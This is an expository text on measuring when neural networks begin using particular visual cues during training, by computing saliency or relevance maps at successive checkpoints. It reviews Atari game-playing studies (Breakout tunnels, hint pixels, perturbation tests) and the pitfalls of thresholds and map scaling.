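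## Turning a series of maps into a measured onset

Dating a network's switch from the tabby's bell to its face takes a separate measure for each place, computed in the same way at every checkpoint. The onset of a cue is the first checkpoint at which a stated measure of its use passes a threshold fixed in advance. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Save checkpoints throughout training, starting with the untrained network.
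2. Choose a fixed set of probe images.
3. Choose the output that the maps will explain, and keep it the same for each image.
4. Compute a map for every probe image at every checkpoint, with one method and one set of settings.
5. Mark the region of each cue in each image, and do the same for a conspicuous object that the network has no reason to use.
6. Reduce each map to one number per region, and average over the images.
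7. Repeat for several training runs with different random seeds.
8. Set a threshold before looking at the results, and read off the onset in each run.

Lapuschkin and colleagues did most of this for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. They trained six networks for 200 epochs each, saved a checkpoint after every epoch, and measured how much relevance fell on the ball, the paddle and the tunnels that strong players dig through the wall. They reported curves but did not set a threshold. Their first checkpoint comes after 100,000 weight updates, so the series does not include an untrained network.

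### Probe images

Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded 2,000 frames from a fully trained network's game and gave every checkpoint the same 500 frames from the early part and 500 from the late part. They did not use frames from each checkpoint's own play because an untrained player soon loses the ball and never digs a tunnel, so its maps would show no relevance on the tunnel only because its frames contain none. Later checkpoints would dig tunnels, and the measure would rise even if the network's response to tunnels had never changed. Greydanus and colleagues also used frames from fully trained networks' games.

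The drawback is that early checkpoints are then tested on situations they would never reach in their own play. A tunnel highlighted in the saliency map at epoch 5 would be evidence that the network responds to tunnels, but not that tunnels affected how it played at the time.

The set of images can also change less visibly. Howard and colleagues trained a one-dimensional convolutional network to sort elliptic curves into two classes, using a sequence of 1,229 numbers for each curve. Their map for each class averages the gradients over the curves the network currently assigns to it. As the network's answers change, curves move from one average to the other, and this alone can alter the maps. Averaging over the curves that truly belong to each class would keep the set fixed.

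The probe images should also contain the cue. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a demonstration by Google's PAIR research group, describes a classifier trained on photographs in which half the cats had a watermark in the corner. The classifier mistook many cats without a watermark for dogs, probably because the watermark was missing, but very few of the saliency maps for those images highlighted the empty corner. If the watermark's onset were measured on such images, it might come out too late or never appear.

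### The output to explain

People often map the score of whichever class the network predicts. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) does this to compare saliency methods on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes. This is reasonable for one trained network, but in a series the predicted class can change between checkpoints. If the cat-and-dog classifier takes the tabby for a dog at epoch 2 and for a cat at epoch 3, the first map is of the dog score and the second is of the cat score. A small shift in the last layer's biases could flip the prediction without altering the gradient of either score, yet the gradient map would switch from one score's gradient to the other's.

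Explaining the true class at every checkpoint keeps the target fixed. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) does this for text classifiers, where the maps score words or parts of words instead of pixels. Games have no true class, so Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the move with the highest score at each checkpoint, which meant their target could switch from "left" to "right" between epochs. They could have explained the final network's choice for each frame at every checkpoint instead. Greydanus and colleagues' blur method doesn't require choosing a move, because it adds up the changes in all the action scores.

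Even a map of a fixed class score can miss a cue. In a two-class network, the answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the bell affects the answer only by lowering the dog score, it will be dark on every map of the cat score. A map of the cat score minus the dog score would show it, and a gradient map of this difference still takes only one backward pass.

### Spacing the checkpoints

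Checkpoints ten epochs apart can date an onset only to within ten epochs, and the gaps in published series are often wide. Greydanus and colleagues' checkpoints are ten million frames apart in a run of 40 million. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares game-playing programs at 0, 100,000, 500,000, 800,000 and 995,000 steps. If a cue first appears in the maps at 500,000 steps, the program could have started using it at any point in the preceding 400,000, which is two fifths of the run.

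Early checkpoints should be closer together because networks often change fastest at the start. In Howard and colleagues' ten-epoch run, the map was noise at epoch 1, smooth by epoch 4 and concentrated in one part of the sequence by epoch 7. Checkpoints only at epochs 0 and 10 would have missed these changes. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) lists the epochs at which three photograph classifiers came closest to 25%, 50% and 75% accuracy on the training set. They were 5, 21 and 207 for VGG-16, 1, 11 and 121 for InceptionV3, and 1, 3 and 96 for ConvNeXt. A schedule that doubles, such as epochs 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, suits this pattern better than even spacing. For InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt, saving a few checkpoints within the first epoch would also make sense.

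Storage is rarely an obstacle for small networks. The main network in the Breakout study has about 1.7 million weights, so at four bytes per weight all 1,200 checkpoints take about 8 gigabytes. Larger networks are harder to record in detail. In *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) logged the weights of a ResNet-50 classifier along with its answers on validation images, and even a thinned-out log could exceed two terabytes per run.

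Computing time can be a tighter limit, especially with the blur method. To save time, one can store many checkpoints, compute maps for every tenth one, and then compute the skipped maps only between the two sampled checkpoints where the measure crosses the threshold. This can miss a cue that the network started and stopped using between two sampled checkpoints.

### Relative relevance

Lapuschkin and colleagues' measure, relative relevance, compares an object's share of the map with its share of the image:

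r = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (image area / object area)

Suppose a ball covers 2 by 2 pixels of an 84 by 84 frame. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew a rectangle around the ball with two pixels of padding on every side, which in this case gives a region of 36 pixels. If it holds 4% of the relevance, then

r = 0.04 × 7,056 / 36 = 7.84

so the average pixel in the region has almost eight times the relevance of the average pixel in the frame. An even spread gives r = 1 for any region. The division by total relevance also matters in a training series. Better-trained networks tend to predict higher rewards, and since LRP divides up the predicted reward, the relevance of every object would otherwise tend to rise together.

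The value depends heavily on how the region is drawn. If the ball's own four pixels hold half of that 4%, a region without padding gives r = 35.3. Padding matters even more for gradient maps. In Breakout, these were bright around the ball instead of on it, so a tight box would miss most of the response. The networks also see four successive frames at once, so a moving ball can leave relevance in four places. When two objects are close together, their regions may overlap. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the paddle only in frames where its region did not overlap the ball's, and measured the ball only when it was below the bricks.

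The highest possible r is the image area divided by the region's area, which is 196 for the 36-pixel region but only 19.6 for one ten times as large. Comparing an object's curve with its own earlier values is therefore safer than comparing the heights of two objects' curves. Even then, r can fall without the network relying on the object less. If the paddle has 2 of the 20 units of relevance in the image and the ball then gains another 20, the paddle's r halves even though it still has 2 units.

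### Positive and negative relevance

Relative relevance works as a share only when all the scores in a map have the same sign, and with LRP's z-rule they often don't. Suppose a map has three pixels, with a score of 4 on the ball and scores of 6 and −9 elsewhere. The total is 1, so the ball's share is 400%. If the −9 becomes −11, the total is −1 and the ball's share is −400%, although the ball's score is still 4. The z-rule's total is roughly the network's output score, so this problem is likely whenever that score is near zero.

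Lapuschkin and colleagues kept the shares between 0 and 100% by using the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, also called the z⁺-rule. This gives every pixel's relevance the same sign as the output, but the maps may not show changes in the later layers.

Maps from other methods first have to be converted to non-negative scores. In the three-pixel example, the ball's share is 21% with absolute values, 40% with the negative score set to zero, and 12% with squared scores. Setting negative scores to zero keeps only the evidence for the class, while absolute values also count the evidence against it, and squaring favours the strongest pixels. The CLEVR-XAI paper tried ten ways of turning the three colour values at each pixel into one non-negative number and reported the best result for each method. That was possible because the object each question was about was known. In a training series nobody knows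 the true onset, so trying ten conversions and keeping the one with the clearest onset would make chance patterns look like findings. The conversion should therefore be fixed before the maps are computed.

### Maps scaled to their own maximum

Researchers usually divide the values in a published map by the largest value in that map. Howard and colleagues do this so that "only the shape matters", and Lapuschkin and colleagues do it for their pictures. This makes each map easy to see but hides how weak an early map is.

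The following two maps have 100 pixels each. The early map has one pixel at 0.004, 50 at 0.003 and 49 at 0.001. The late map has four pixels at 0.4, all on the cat's face, and 96 at 0.004. By chance, the early map's brightest pixel and three of its 0.003 pixels also fall on the face.

| | Early map | Late map |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel after scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Average pixel after scaling | 0.51 | 0.05 |
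| Unscaled total | 0.203 | 1.984 |
| Entropy | 6.45 bits | 3.60 bits |
| Relative relevance of the face | 1.6 | 20.2 |

The unscaled totals suggest that the network hardly responded to anything at first. Scaling makes the brightest pixel equally bright in both maps, which leaves the early map about ten times brighter on average. This can make it look as if the network used the whole picture at first and used only the face later.

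Entropy measures how widely the map is spread. If pᵢ is pixel i's share of the total,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A 100-pixel map has the highest possible entropy, 6.64 bits, when its saliency is spread evenly, so the early map is close to even. The late map is about as concentrated as one with its saliency spread evenly over 12 pixels.

Relative relevance and entropy depend only on shares, so scaling a map doesn't change them, and they can't show that a map is weak. The unscaled total can, but it can also rise only because the class scores have grown. For example, doubling all the weights and biases in the last layer doubles every class score and every gradient without changing which class wins. It is best to report the unscaled total and the entropy beside each scaled map, along with the typical size of the class scores at that checkpoint.

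### Other ways to summarise a map

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness for dating a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Relative relevance | Average relevance in a region, compared with the whole image | Depends on how the region is drawn |
| Frobenius norm | Overall strength, with extra weight on bright pixels | Does not refer to any region |
| Entropy | How widely the map is spread | Does not refer to any region |
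| Structural similarity of successive maps | How much the map changed | Depends on scaling, noise and checkpoint spacing |
| Share of the brightest pixels inside a box | Whether the strongest responses fall on the cue | Ignores how strong they are |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the summed squared scores. Between the two example maps it rises 35-fold, from 0.023 to 0.80, while the total rises only about 10-fold. In *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues tracked norm and entropy for LRP and Grad-CAM on two standard sets of small images. They concluded that both measures develop independently of how well the network generalises, and that Grad-CAM's values were too volatile to give significant results. Neither norm nor entropy can show whether a network has narrowed its focus to the face or to the bell.

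Grad-CAM can also produce blank maps. For some pictures in the CLEVR-XAI study, its final ReLU left no positive values, and the study discarded those pictures. In a training series, the number of blank maps may differ between checkpoints, so discarding them would change the set of probe images from one checkpoint to another. It is better to report how many maps are blank at each checkpoint.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two maps x and y through their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ:

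SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The constants keep the division stable, and Daroya and colleagues set them to 0.01 and 0.03. For weak maps, these constants can outweigh the other terms. Suppose two speckled maps like the early one above have the same values but no correlation between them. Without scaling, their variances are about 0.000001, far below C₂, and the SSIM is 1.00, as if the maps were identical. Scaling each map to its own maximum lowers the SSIM to 0.19. A series of unscaled maps could therefore appear perfectly stable early in training, while the same maps after scaling appear to change completely at every step. Uneven checkpoint spacing also affects the comparison, because maps from neighbouring epochs have had less time to diverge than maps ten epochs apart.

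Google PAIR's measure takes the brightest 0.5% of pixels and counts how many fall inside the smallest rectangle around the watermark. In a 224 by 224 picture, that is about 251 pixels. If the rectangle covers 2% of the picture, about five of them would land there by chance. The CLEVR-XAI paper uses a similar measure that takes as many of the brightest pixels as the region contains. These measures are less sensitive than relative relevance to a few extreme values, but they can't reflect further concentration once all the selected pixels are inside the region.

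### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to be higher than the values of r that occur without learning. Maps from several untrained networks give one range of these values, and the irrelevant object gives another at every stage of training. If the face's r is between 0.7 and 1.9 in ten untrained networks, a threshold of 3 would be reasonable. A pilot run can help set the threshold, as long as it isn't also counted in the results.

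Dhayalkar's stabilisation point shows what can go wrong when the threshold comes from the run itself. Dhayalkar defines the drift Dₜ as one minus the rank correlation between the maps at epochs t − 1 and t, averaged over 500 probe texts. The stabilisation point is the first epoch t at which the average of Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ is no higher than the run's median drift. Each run lasted five epochs, which gives four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If each is lower than the last, the median is (D₃ + D₄)/2. The average at epoch 2, (D₂ + D₃)/2, is higher than the median, and the average at epoch 3 is equal to it. Any run with steadily falling drift therefore stabilises at epoch 3, whatever the network has learned. Dhayalkar reports epoch 3 for every run, across two models and two datasets, with and without an artificial shortcut, but this agreement is weak evidence that the models settled at the same time.

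Placing the onset where a cue reaches half its highest value in the run has a related flaw, because this rule produces an onset for almost any curve that rises, even if the network never uses the cue.

In a long series, an unused region also has many chances to cross the threshold by accident. If it has a 1% chance of doing so at each checkpoint, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false onset over 200 checkpoints is 87%. Requiring two crossings in a row lowers that chance to about 2%. Real checkpoints are not independent, since each network starts from the weights of the one before, so a false rise can last longer than it would if they were. Requiring several crossings in a row still helps, and the first of them still counts as the onset.

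### Reading the onsets from several runs

The following onsets are invented. The checkpoints are at epochs 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 30, and the rule requires r to be above 3 at two checkpoints in a row. The last checkpoint before each onset is in brackets.

| Run | Onset of the bell | Onset of the face | Epochs between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1) | 8 (5) | 3 to 7 |
| 2 | 5 (3) | 15 (10) | 5 to 12 |
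| 3 | 3 (2) | 20 (15) | 12 to 18 |

The bell comes first in every run, and the gaps between checkpoints are too small to reverse the order. The face's onset ranges from epoch 8 to epoch 20, so these runs are better evidence for the order than for the epoch. Even the order needs more runs. If each order were equally likely, three runs would all agree a quarter of the time, and six would all agree about 3% of the time. A run in which the face never passes the threshold should stay in the table as "not by epoch 30", because leaving it out would make the face's onset look earlier and more reliable than it is.

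With checkpoints only every ten epochs, the bell's measured onset would be epoch 10 in all three runs. The face's would also be epoch 10 in the first run, so we couldn't tell which cue the network began to use first in that run.

Dating each run separately is also better than averaging the curves first. Suppose that in each run the face's r jumps from 1 to 6 at its onset and stays there. The average over the three runs is 2.7 from epoch 8, 4.3 from epoch 15 and 6 from epoch 20. On a graph this looks like one network slowly learning to use the face over twelve epochs, even though each of the three began to use it abruptly.

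## Evidence from networks that learn Atari games

A game-playing network learns by playing, without a list of correct moves. Training adjusts its weights so that it gives higher scores to moves that lead to more points, immediately or much later.

Most of the saliency series for such networks come from Breakout. A wall of bricks fills the upper part of the screen, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom to keep a ball in play. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, and the highest rows are worth the most. If the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses it. Strong players clear a narrow column at one side of the wall so that the ball can get through and bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, breaking many valuable bricks without returning to the paddle. Digging this tunnel earns extra points only much later, so a response to it would be a sign that a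 network had learned more than to follow the ball.

### Checkpoints ten million frames apart

Greydanus and colleagues made two blur maps at each checkpoint, one for the network's choice of move and one for its estimate of future reward. The checkpoints were ten million training frames apart, and the maps used frames from games played by fully trained networks.

In Breakout, the untrained network's saliency maps had no clear focus. With training, the map for the choice of move increasingly highlighted the ball and the paddle, while the map for the reward estimate highlighted the upper left corner, at the end of the wall where the trained network tunnels. The two outputs came to depend on different parts of the screen, so reporting a single onset of cue use for the whole network would have been misleading.

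In SpaceInvaders, the player shoots at rows of aliens from a ship behind a shield. The maps of half-trained networks were bright around the shield, and Greydanus and colleagues concluded that these networks were firing upwards without aiming. Later maps were bright around individual aliens and the high-value ship at the top of the screen. The Pong maps changed least, shifting slightly towards the ball.

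These observations come from inspecting the maps by eye, without measuring them, and they depend heavily on the choice of frame. In one frame from the trained Breakout network's game, the reward estimate hardly responded to anything. Its map was bright at the far left of the wall 20 frames later and stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. Anyone using the earlier frame as a probe image would have found no response to the tunnel, even at the end of training.

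A cue can also grow darker in the saliency map as a network gets better at using it. The trained Pong network beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While it lined up this shot, its own paddle was bright and the approaching ball was dark. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move fully predictably, so the network needs little information from any single frame. Its memory may supply the rest, since the blur does not affect earlier frames. When they shrank the memory's contents by 1%, the network's choice of move changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the network may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Still, a falling saliency curve for the ball would not prove that a network had stopped using it.

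The best support for the method comes from a test in which the researchers planted the cue. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded an expert network's preferred move, and trained new networks to predict that move. For a control group, the hint pixels were random. After three million frames, both groups played at or above human level, and nobody could tell them apart by how they played. Their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels were bright in the first group's maps. This shows that blur maps can reveal a strong, isolated shortcut. A tunnel is harder to check, because it is part of the wall and also lies in the ball's path.

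The maps also helped diagnose a failure in Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Several partly trained networks responded to the corridors they had already emptied but not to the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues therefore checked the rewards. Being caught by a ghost earned zero, the same as an uneventful move, so the fault lay in the sparse rewards rather than in the network's design.

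### Ball first, then paddle, then tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues measured this kind of change using relative relevance, which is an object's share of the relevance in an LRP map divided by its share of the frame's area. They computed it for maps from 200 checkpoints in each of six runs.

Their networks learned by Q-learning. For every possible move, the network predicts the total reward that will follow, written Q, and the player usually makes the move with the highest prediction. After each move, training pulls the prediction towards

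r + γ · max Q(next frames, next move)

where r is the reward just received and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a point thus spreads backwards, from the moment the ball hits a brick to the moves that sent it there. The training batches come from a replay memory, a large store of past situations.

On average over the six runs, the ball's relevance rose first and the paddle's followed a few epochs later. The tunnel's relevance rose much later and levelled off at about epoch 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues date the networks' first attempts to dig to roughly epoch 40, but they also say that the tunnel came into focus after epoch 50, a million weight updates later. Without a threshold fixed in advance, there is no way to choose between these epochs, so the most precise estimate is about "between epochs 40 and 50".

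Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the order to how directly each object predicts reward. The ball's position and direction indicate that a point or a loss is coming. The paddle affects the score only by keeping the ball in play, so the network has to connect a move with points scored many frames later. Building a tunnel requires planning even further ahead.

The ball and the paddle stood out on the maps before the networks could play even moderately well. From this, Lapuschkin and colleagues infer that the convolutional filters had already adapted to the moving objects, while the top layers could not yet turn that information into good moves. The LRP rule they chose suits this conclusion because the maps it produces mainly reflect changes in the earlier layers. For the same reason, the maps are weaker evidence about when the choice of move began to depend on either object.

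A second measure, which uses no maps, compares the network's predictions for different moves:

Δq = (highest Q − lowest Q) / highest Q

If the predictions for four moves are 2.00, 1.99, 1.98 and 1.96, Δq is 0.02 and the choice hardly matters. If the lowest is 1.20 instead, Δq is 0.40. At epoch 2, Δq fluctuated with no apparent pattern. By epoch 20 it had distinct peaks, and at epoch 200 it was close to zero except when a falling ball was so near that the paddle had to act. Over the same period, the relevance narrowed onto the ball. Because the predictions for different moves also came to differ mainly when the choice mattered, it is less likely that the brighter ball was only an effect of the mapping method.

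The fully trained network's maps also changed during a game. Early on, nearly all the relevance was on the ball, and the paddle became relevant only briefly as the ball came down towards it. After the ball hit a brick in the third row and doubled its speed, relevance spread to the left-hand column, where the network was digging a tunnel. Once the tunnel was open, a cloud of relevance stayed above the wall, even while the ball was below it. Lapuschkin and colleagues take this cloud as a clear sign of strategy. The cloud is consistent with strategy, but it could also appear only because an open tunnel and a half-empty wall predict a high score.

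Training can remove a useful response as well as add one. Late in a game, the trained network sometimes failed to launch a new ball after losing one. It kept choosing "right" when the paddle was already half hidden at the edge of the screen, so the picture stayed the same and the network repeated its choice. The game resumed only because the researchers had made 10% of the moves random. Networks learn to press "fire" early in training, but according to Lapuschkin and colleagues, training had included too few lost balls this late in a game for the network to press it there. A series that recorded only when each response first appeared would miss its later disappearance.

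### Other architectures and memory sizes

The standard network has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and a replay memory of one million situations. Lapuschkin and colleagues changed each of these in turn.

| Change to the standard network | The tunnel's relevance |
|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers, with fewer filters | Rises in two stages and ends higher |
| One fully connected layer | Never becomes prominent |
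| Memory of 50,000 situations | Rises earlier and more gradually, and ends lower |
| Memory of 5 million situations | Rises later and more abruptly, and ends higher |

In the network with two convolutional layers, the saliency maps focused on the ball and the paddle about five epochs later than in the standard network. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that shallower networks are slower to recognise objects but can still develop a strategy afterwards. However, the shallower network also has half as many filters in each convolutional layer and a smaller fully connected layer, and any of these differences could have caused the delay.

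The network with one fully connected layer picked up the ball and the paddle very early but never became a good player. It followed the ball with the paddle and returned only three balls out of four. It serves as a control because the tunnel did not become bright in its heatmaps, as it should have if LRP brightened the tunnel simply because of what the frames looked like. This suggests that the rise in the standard network reflects something learned, although the difference could also arise because the two architectures pass relevance back through different layers.

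Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that a large memory stays full of short, clumsy games from early in training, which delays the change of strategy. A small memory replaces them sooner but holds too little skilled play for the network to learn tunnelling well. When tunnelling begins therefore depends on the memory's size, which is independent of the game and the network's layers, so "epoch 40 to 50" describes one training set-up, not Breakout networks in general.

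### Why the gradient maps never showed the tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurement with gradient maps of the same six networks. These maps followed the general area of the ball, but the tunnel remained dark in all six runs. Gradient maps alone would have shown no sign of a change in strategy.

Gradient maps show only the effect of tiny changes. The area around the ball is bright because the prediction would change if the ball were slightly to one side. An open tunnel could strongly affect the prediction and still be dark on the map. Suppose one term in the prediction is 1 − ReLU(b − 0.2), where b is the brightness of a pixel in the tunnel. The pixel is black, so b is 0, the term is 1 and the gradient is zero. Putting the brick back might raise b to 0.6, which would lower the term to 0.6.

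On this account, LRP showed a real dependence that the gradient did not. But LRP could also have brightened the tunnel even if the network did not depend on it. The usual rules give no relevance to a black pixel, because it contributes nothing to the next layer. Most of a Breakout frame is black, including the tunnel, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used the w²-rule for the first layer instead. This rule divides each neuron's relevance among the pixels in proportion to their squared weights and ignores the pixel values.

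Suppose a neuron is connected to a black tunnel pixel by a weight of 0.6 and to a brick pixel of brightness 1 by a weight of 0.3. Its activation is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, all of it from the brick. The w²-rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, 0.36 and 0.09, so it gives 80% to the tunnel. The first-layer filters in these networks cover 8 by 8 pixels, enough to include part of the tunnel and the bricks beside it. Some of the tunnel's brightness in the saliency map may therefore be due to the neighbouring bricks.

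The rise still reflects a change in the weights, because the frames and the rules stayed the same at every checkpoint. The networks also began to dig at about the same time, which is evidence that doesn't depend on LRP. It is uncertain whether they had started to use the sight of the tunnel, because a network that sent the ball to the left by habit, or responded to the remaining bricks, could produce both results. The evidence for when the networks began to use the ball is stronger, since gradient maps also follow the ball, though less sharply. The evidence for the tunnel comes from LRP and observed play. Filling in the tunnel to see whether the predictions changed would have been a more direct test than either.

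### Moving the tunnel and changing the score

Researchers seldom run such tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for claims about game-playing networks, 46 claims in all. All 46 took bright areas to show what the network was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three had any further evidence, and for one of those it was more saliency maps, from several runs of the game.

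Eight of the 46 claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, including the one about entering a "tunneling mode", and none had a supporting experiment. The list leaves out the hint-pixel test, which did include an experiment. The survey covered four kinds of saliency map but not LRP, so it also leaves out the Breakout measurements of Lapuschkin and colleagues.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three popular kinds of claim. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state while keeping the frames realistic. They first tested the claim that a bright tunnel in the saliency map means the network has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim for it. If so, moving the tunnel should move the bright area with it.

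In the original frame, the blur map was intensely bright at the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues reflected the bricks from left to right, the bright pattern did not appear at the tunnel's new position, even when they also reflected the ball and the paddle. When they slid the wall sideways in small steps, the map dimmed at the tunnel as the wall moved left and brightened as it moved right. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location, and that the network had not learned to aim at tunnels wherever they appeared.

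That rules out a general concept of a tunnel more clearly than it rules out any use of this particular tunnel. Training puts little pressure on a network that always digs on the same side to learn about the other side. Its fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so what it learns about one corner need not carry over to the opposite one. The Breakout experiment also recorded only saliency, so it does not show whether the network sent the ball towards the displaced tunnel.

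The second experiment did measure behaviour. In Amidar, the player has to cover a grid of passages while avoiding enemies, and the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's own figure. The game always unfolds in the same way, so the score could work as a clock that shows how far along a memorised route the player has come. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways:

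- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

They played 50 games of each kind and recorded the first 1,000 steps. All four changes altered the reward over time, usually because the player died early, but the score stayed about as bright as in the ordinary game. For maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between changes in reward and saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

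The maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it affected the play. But they could not show what the network used the score for, or that relying on it was now causing mistakes. Likewise, the score could look equally bright in maps from two training checkpoints even if it was harmless at one and a dangerous shortcut at the other.

In their last experiment, Atrey and colleagues tested whether enemies in videos of Amidar grew brighter as they approached the player, as they seemed to. Across 1,000 frames, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between distance and brightness. The blur maps showed a weak one, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations were mixed in sign and all within 0.13 of zero, so the weak relation apparently came from something else that varied with distance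 and affected the maps.

The experiments by Atrey and colleagues did not directly test the 2019 tunnel finding of Lapuschkin and colleagues. Atrey and colleagues trained their networks with A2C, a close relative of the method that Greydanus and colleagues used, and not with Q-learning. They used blur, gradient and object-masking maps but not LRP, and they examined only trained networks. None of these researchers moved or filled in the tunnel at the checkpoints of Lapuschkin and colleagues, so the reading of those maps as a growing response to tunnels is untested rather than refuted. The experiments do undermine the inference from a bright tunnel on a saliency map to a network that aims at tunnels, and that inference is no safer with LRP until someone checks it.

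### Comparison with human players

Researchers can rely less on their own interpretation of a series of saliency maps by comparing it with independently recorded data. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the eye movements of expert players. They trained five networks on each of six Atari games with PPO, another method that learns without a replay memory. At each checkpoint, they computed blur maps for 100 fixed frames per game and compared them with predictions of where a person would look, made by a model trained on the eye-movement data.

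The average correlation between the networks' saliency maps and human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after. Part of this agreement existed before any learning because small, distinct objects attract both human gaze and the untrained networks' maps. During training, the correlation with gaze rose and fell largely in step with the game score (r = 0.81 on average). Any two quantities that grow during training tend to do this, so comparisons with simpler maps are more informative. Similarity to a map of motion in the frame correlated with game score at 0.40, and similarity to a map of contrast in colour, brightness and orientation at −0.26. As play improved, the networks' maps became more like human gaze and less like the contrast map.

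The maps were also consistent between runs, with an average correlation of 0.924 between maps from trained networks that differed only in their random seed. This is reassuring for anyone who can do only a few runs, although some agreement is inevitable because flat areas are dark on every blur map.

Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor, γ. With γ at 0.9, a point 50 moves away counts for only 0.5% of its value, and in Breakout the maps were bright mainly on the ball. At 0.9999, the same point keeps 99.5% of its value, and the maps were bright on the number of lives left, which matters only much later. At the usual value of 0.99, both were bright. So the weight given to later rewards in training can affect which cues a network comes to depend on. This fits Lapuschkin and colleagues' explanation for the late arrival of the tunnel, but Guo and colleagues changed the proposed cause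 directly.

Gaze can also help separate failures of perception from bad decisions. For five of the games, Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames from just before the player lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps resembled human gaze less in these frames than in ordinary ones, which suggests that the network had not picked out the danger. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps resembled human gaze more than usual, and in one example the player ran into a ghost that was bright on the map. Guo and colleagues accept the warning from Atrey and colleagues and treat such findings as hypotheses to test by changing the game.

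### Four learning methods and a test at every million steps

Some recent studies still rely on inspecting series of maps by eye. Pandev used Grad-CAM and LRP maps to compare five programs learning the platform game CoinRun. The maps of a program trained with a curiosity reward narrowed to platform edges and collectible objects, while those of a Q-learning program remained diffuse. The Q-learning program's score also stayed low throughout, so its maps may only reflect a failure to learn. Pandev did not test whether either program used what its maps highlighted.

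Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did test this, and cite the survey by Atrey and colleagues as a reason. They trained ten networks with each of four methods on Breakout, Pong, SpaceInvaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A2C and PPO learn from recent play, while DQN, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used, and QR-DQN are forms of Q-learning with a replay memory. All the networks had the same architecture apart from their outputs, and the maps used the same LRP rules as in 2019.

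For each of 50 fixed frames, Beylier and colleagues added up the relevance on each kind of object. Early in training on Breakout, relevance moved away from the bricks and the displayed score and towards the ball and the paddle under all four methods, before the networks' scores improved noticeably. This supports the 2019 finding that networks pick out these objects before they play well, and extends it to methods that work quite differently.

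Later in training, relevance returned to the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN networks and reached about 60% of the total, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. The game scores did not split the same way. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all ended at around 400 points, while DQN reached about 200.

To test whether the bricks mattered to the networks, Beylier and colleagues recoloured them during play, repeating the test after every million steps of training. They divided the change in score by the original score, so a fall from 400 points to 20 would count as −0.95. The result approached −1, an almost complete failure, for DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed near zero for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any method. This is much stronger evidence than the maps alone, because the maps predicted which networks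 would fail and the control change rules out a general sensitivity to altered pixels.

The result is also relevant to the dispute about tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested an A2C network, and A2C networks depend little on how the bricks look. A Q-learning network might well have reacted differently when they moved the wall. But recolouring every brick is not the same as moving a gap between them, so the recolouring test shows that Q-learning networks depend on the bricks' appearance, but not that they recognise a tunnel.

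In DQN networks, raising the capacity of the replay memory from as few as 100 situations to 100,000 or more increased the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and the networks with small memories coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and these comparisons used only three networks per setting. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also found more relevance on the tunnel with larger memories. The two results may have a common cause, because both concern the same part of the screen.

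Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout series with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and blur maps, using five networks per method. All three kinds of map showed the Q-learning networks' reliance on the bricks, so gradient maps can show a late change in this part of the screen, even though they did not show the tunnel in 2019. The methods agreed less on degrees of importance. In A2C and PPO networks, for which recolouring hardly mattered, SmoothGrad made the bricks look more important than the other maps did. Using freshly collected frames at each checkpoint instead of fixed ones left the overall course the same, but for the Q-learning networks it changed the heights of the ball's and the bricks' curves at some points in training.

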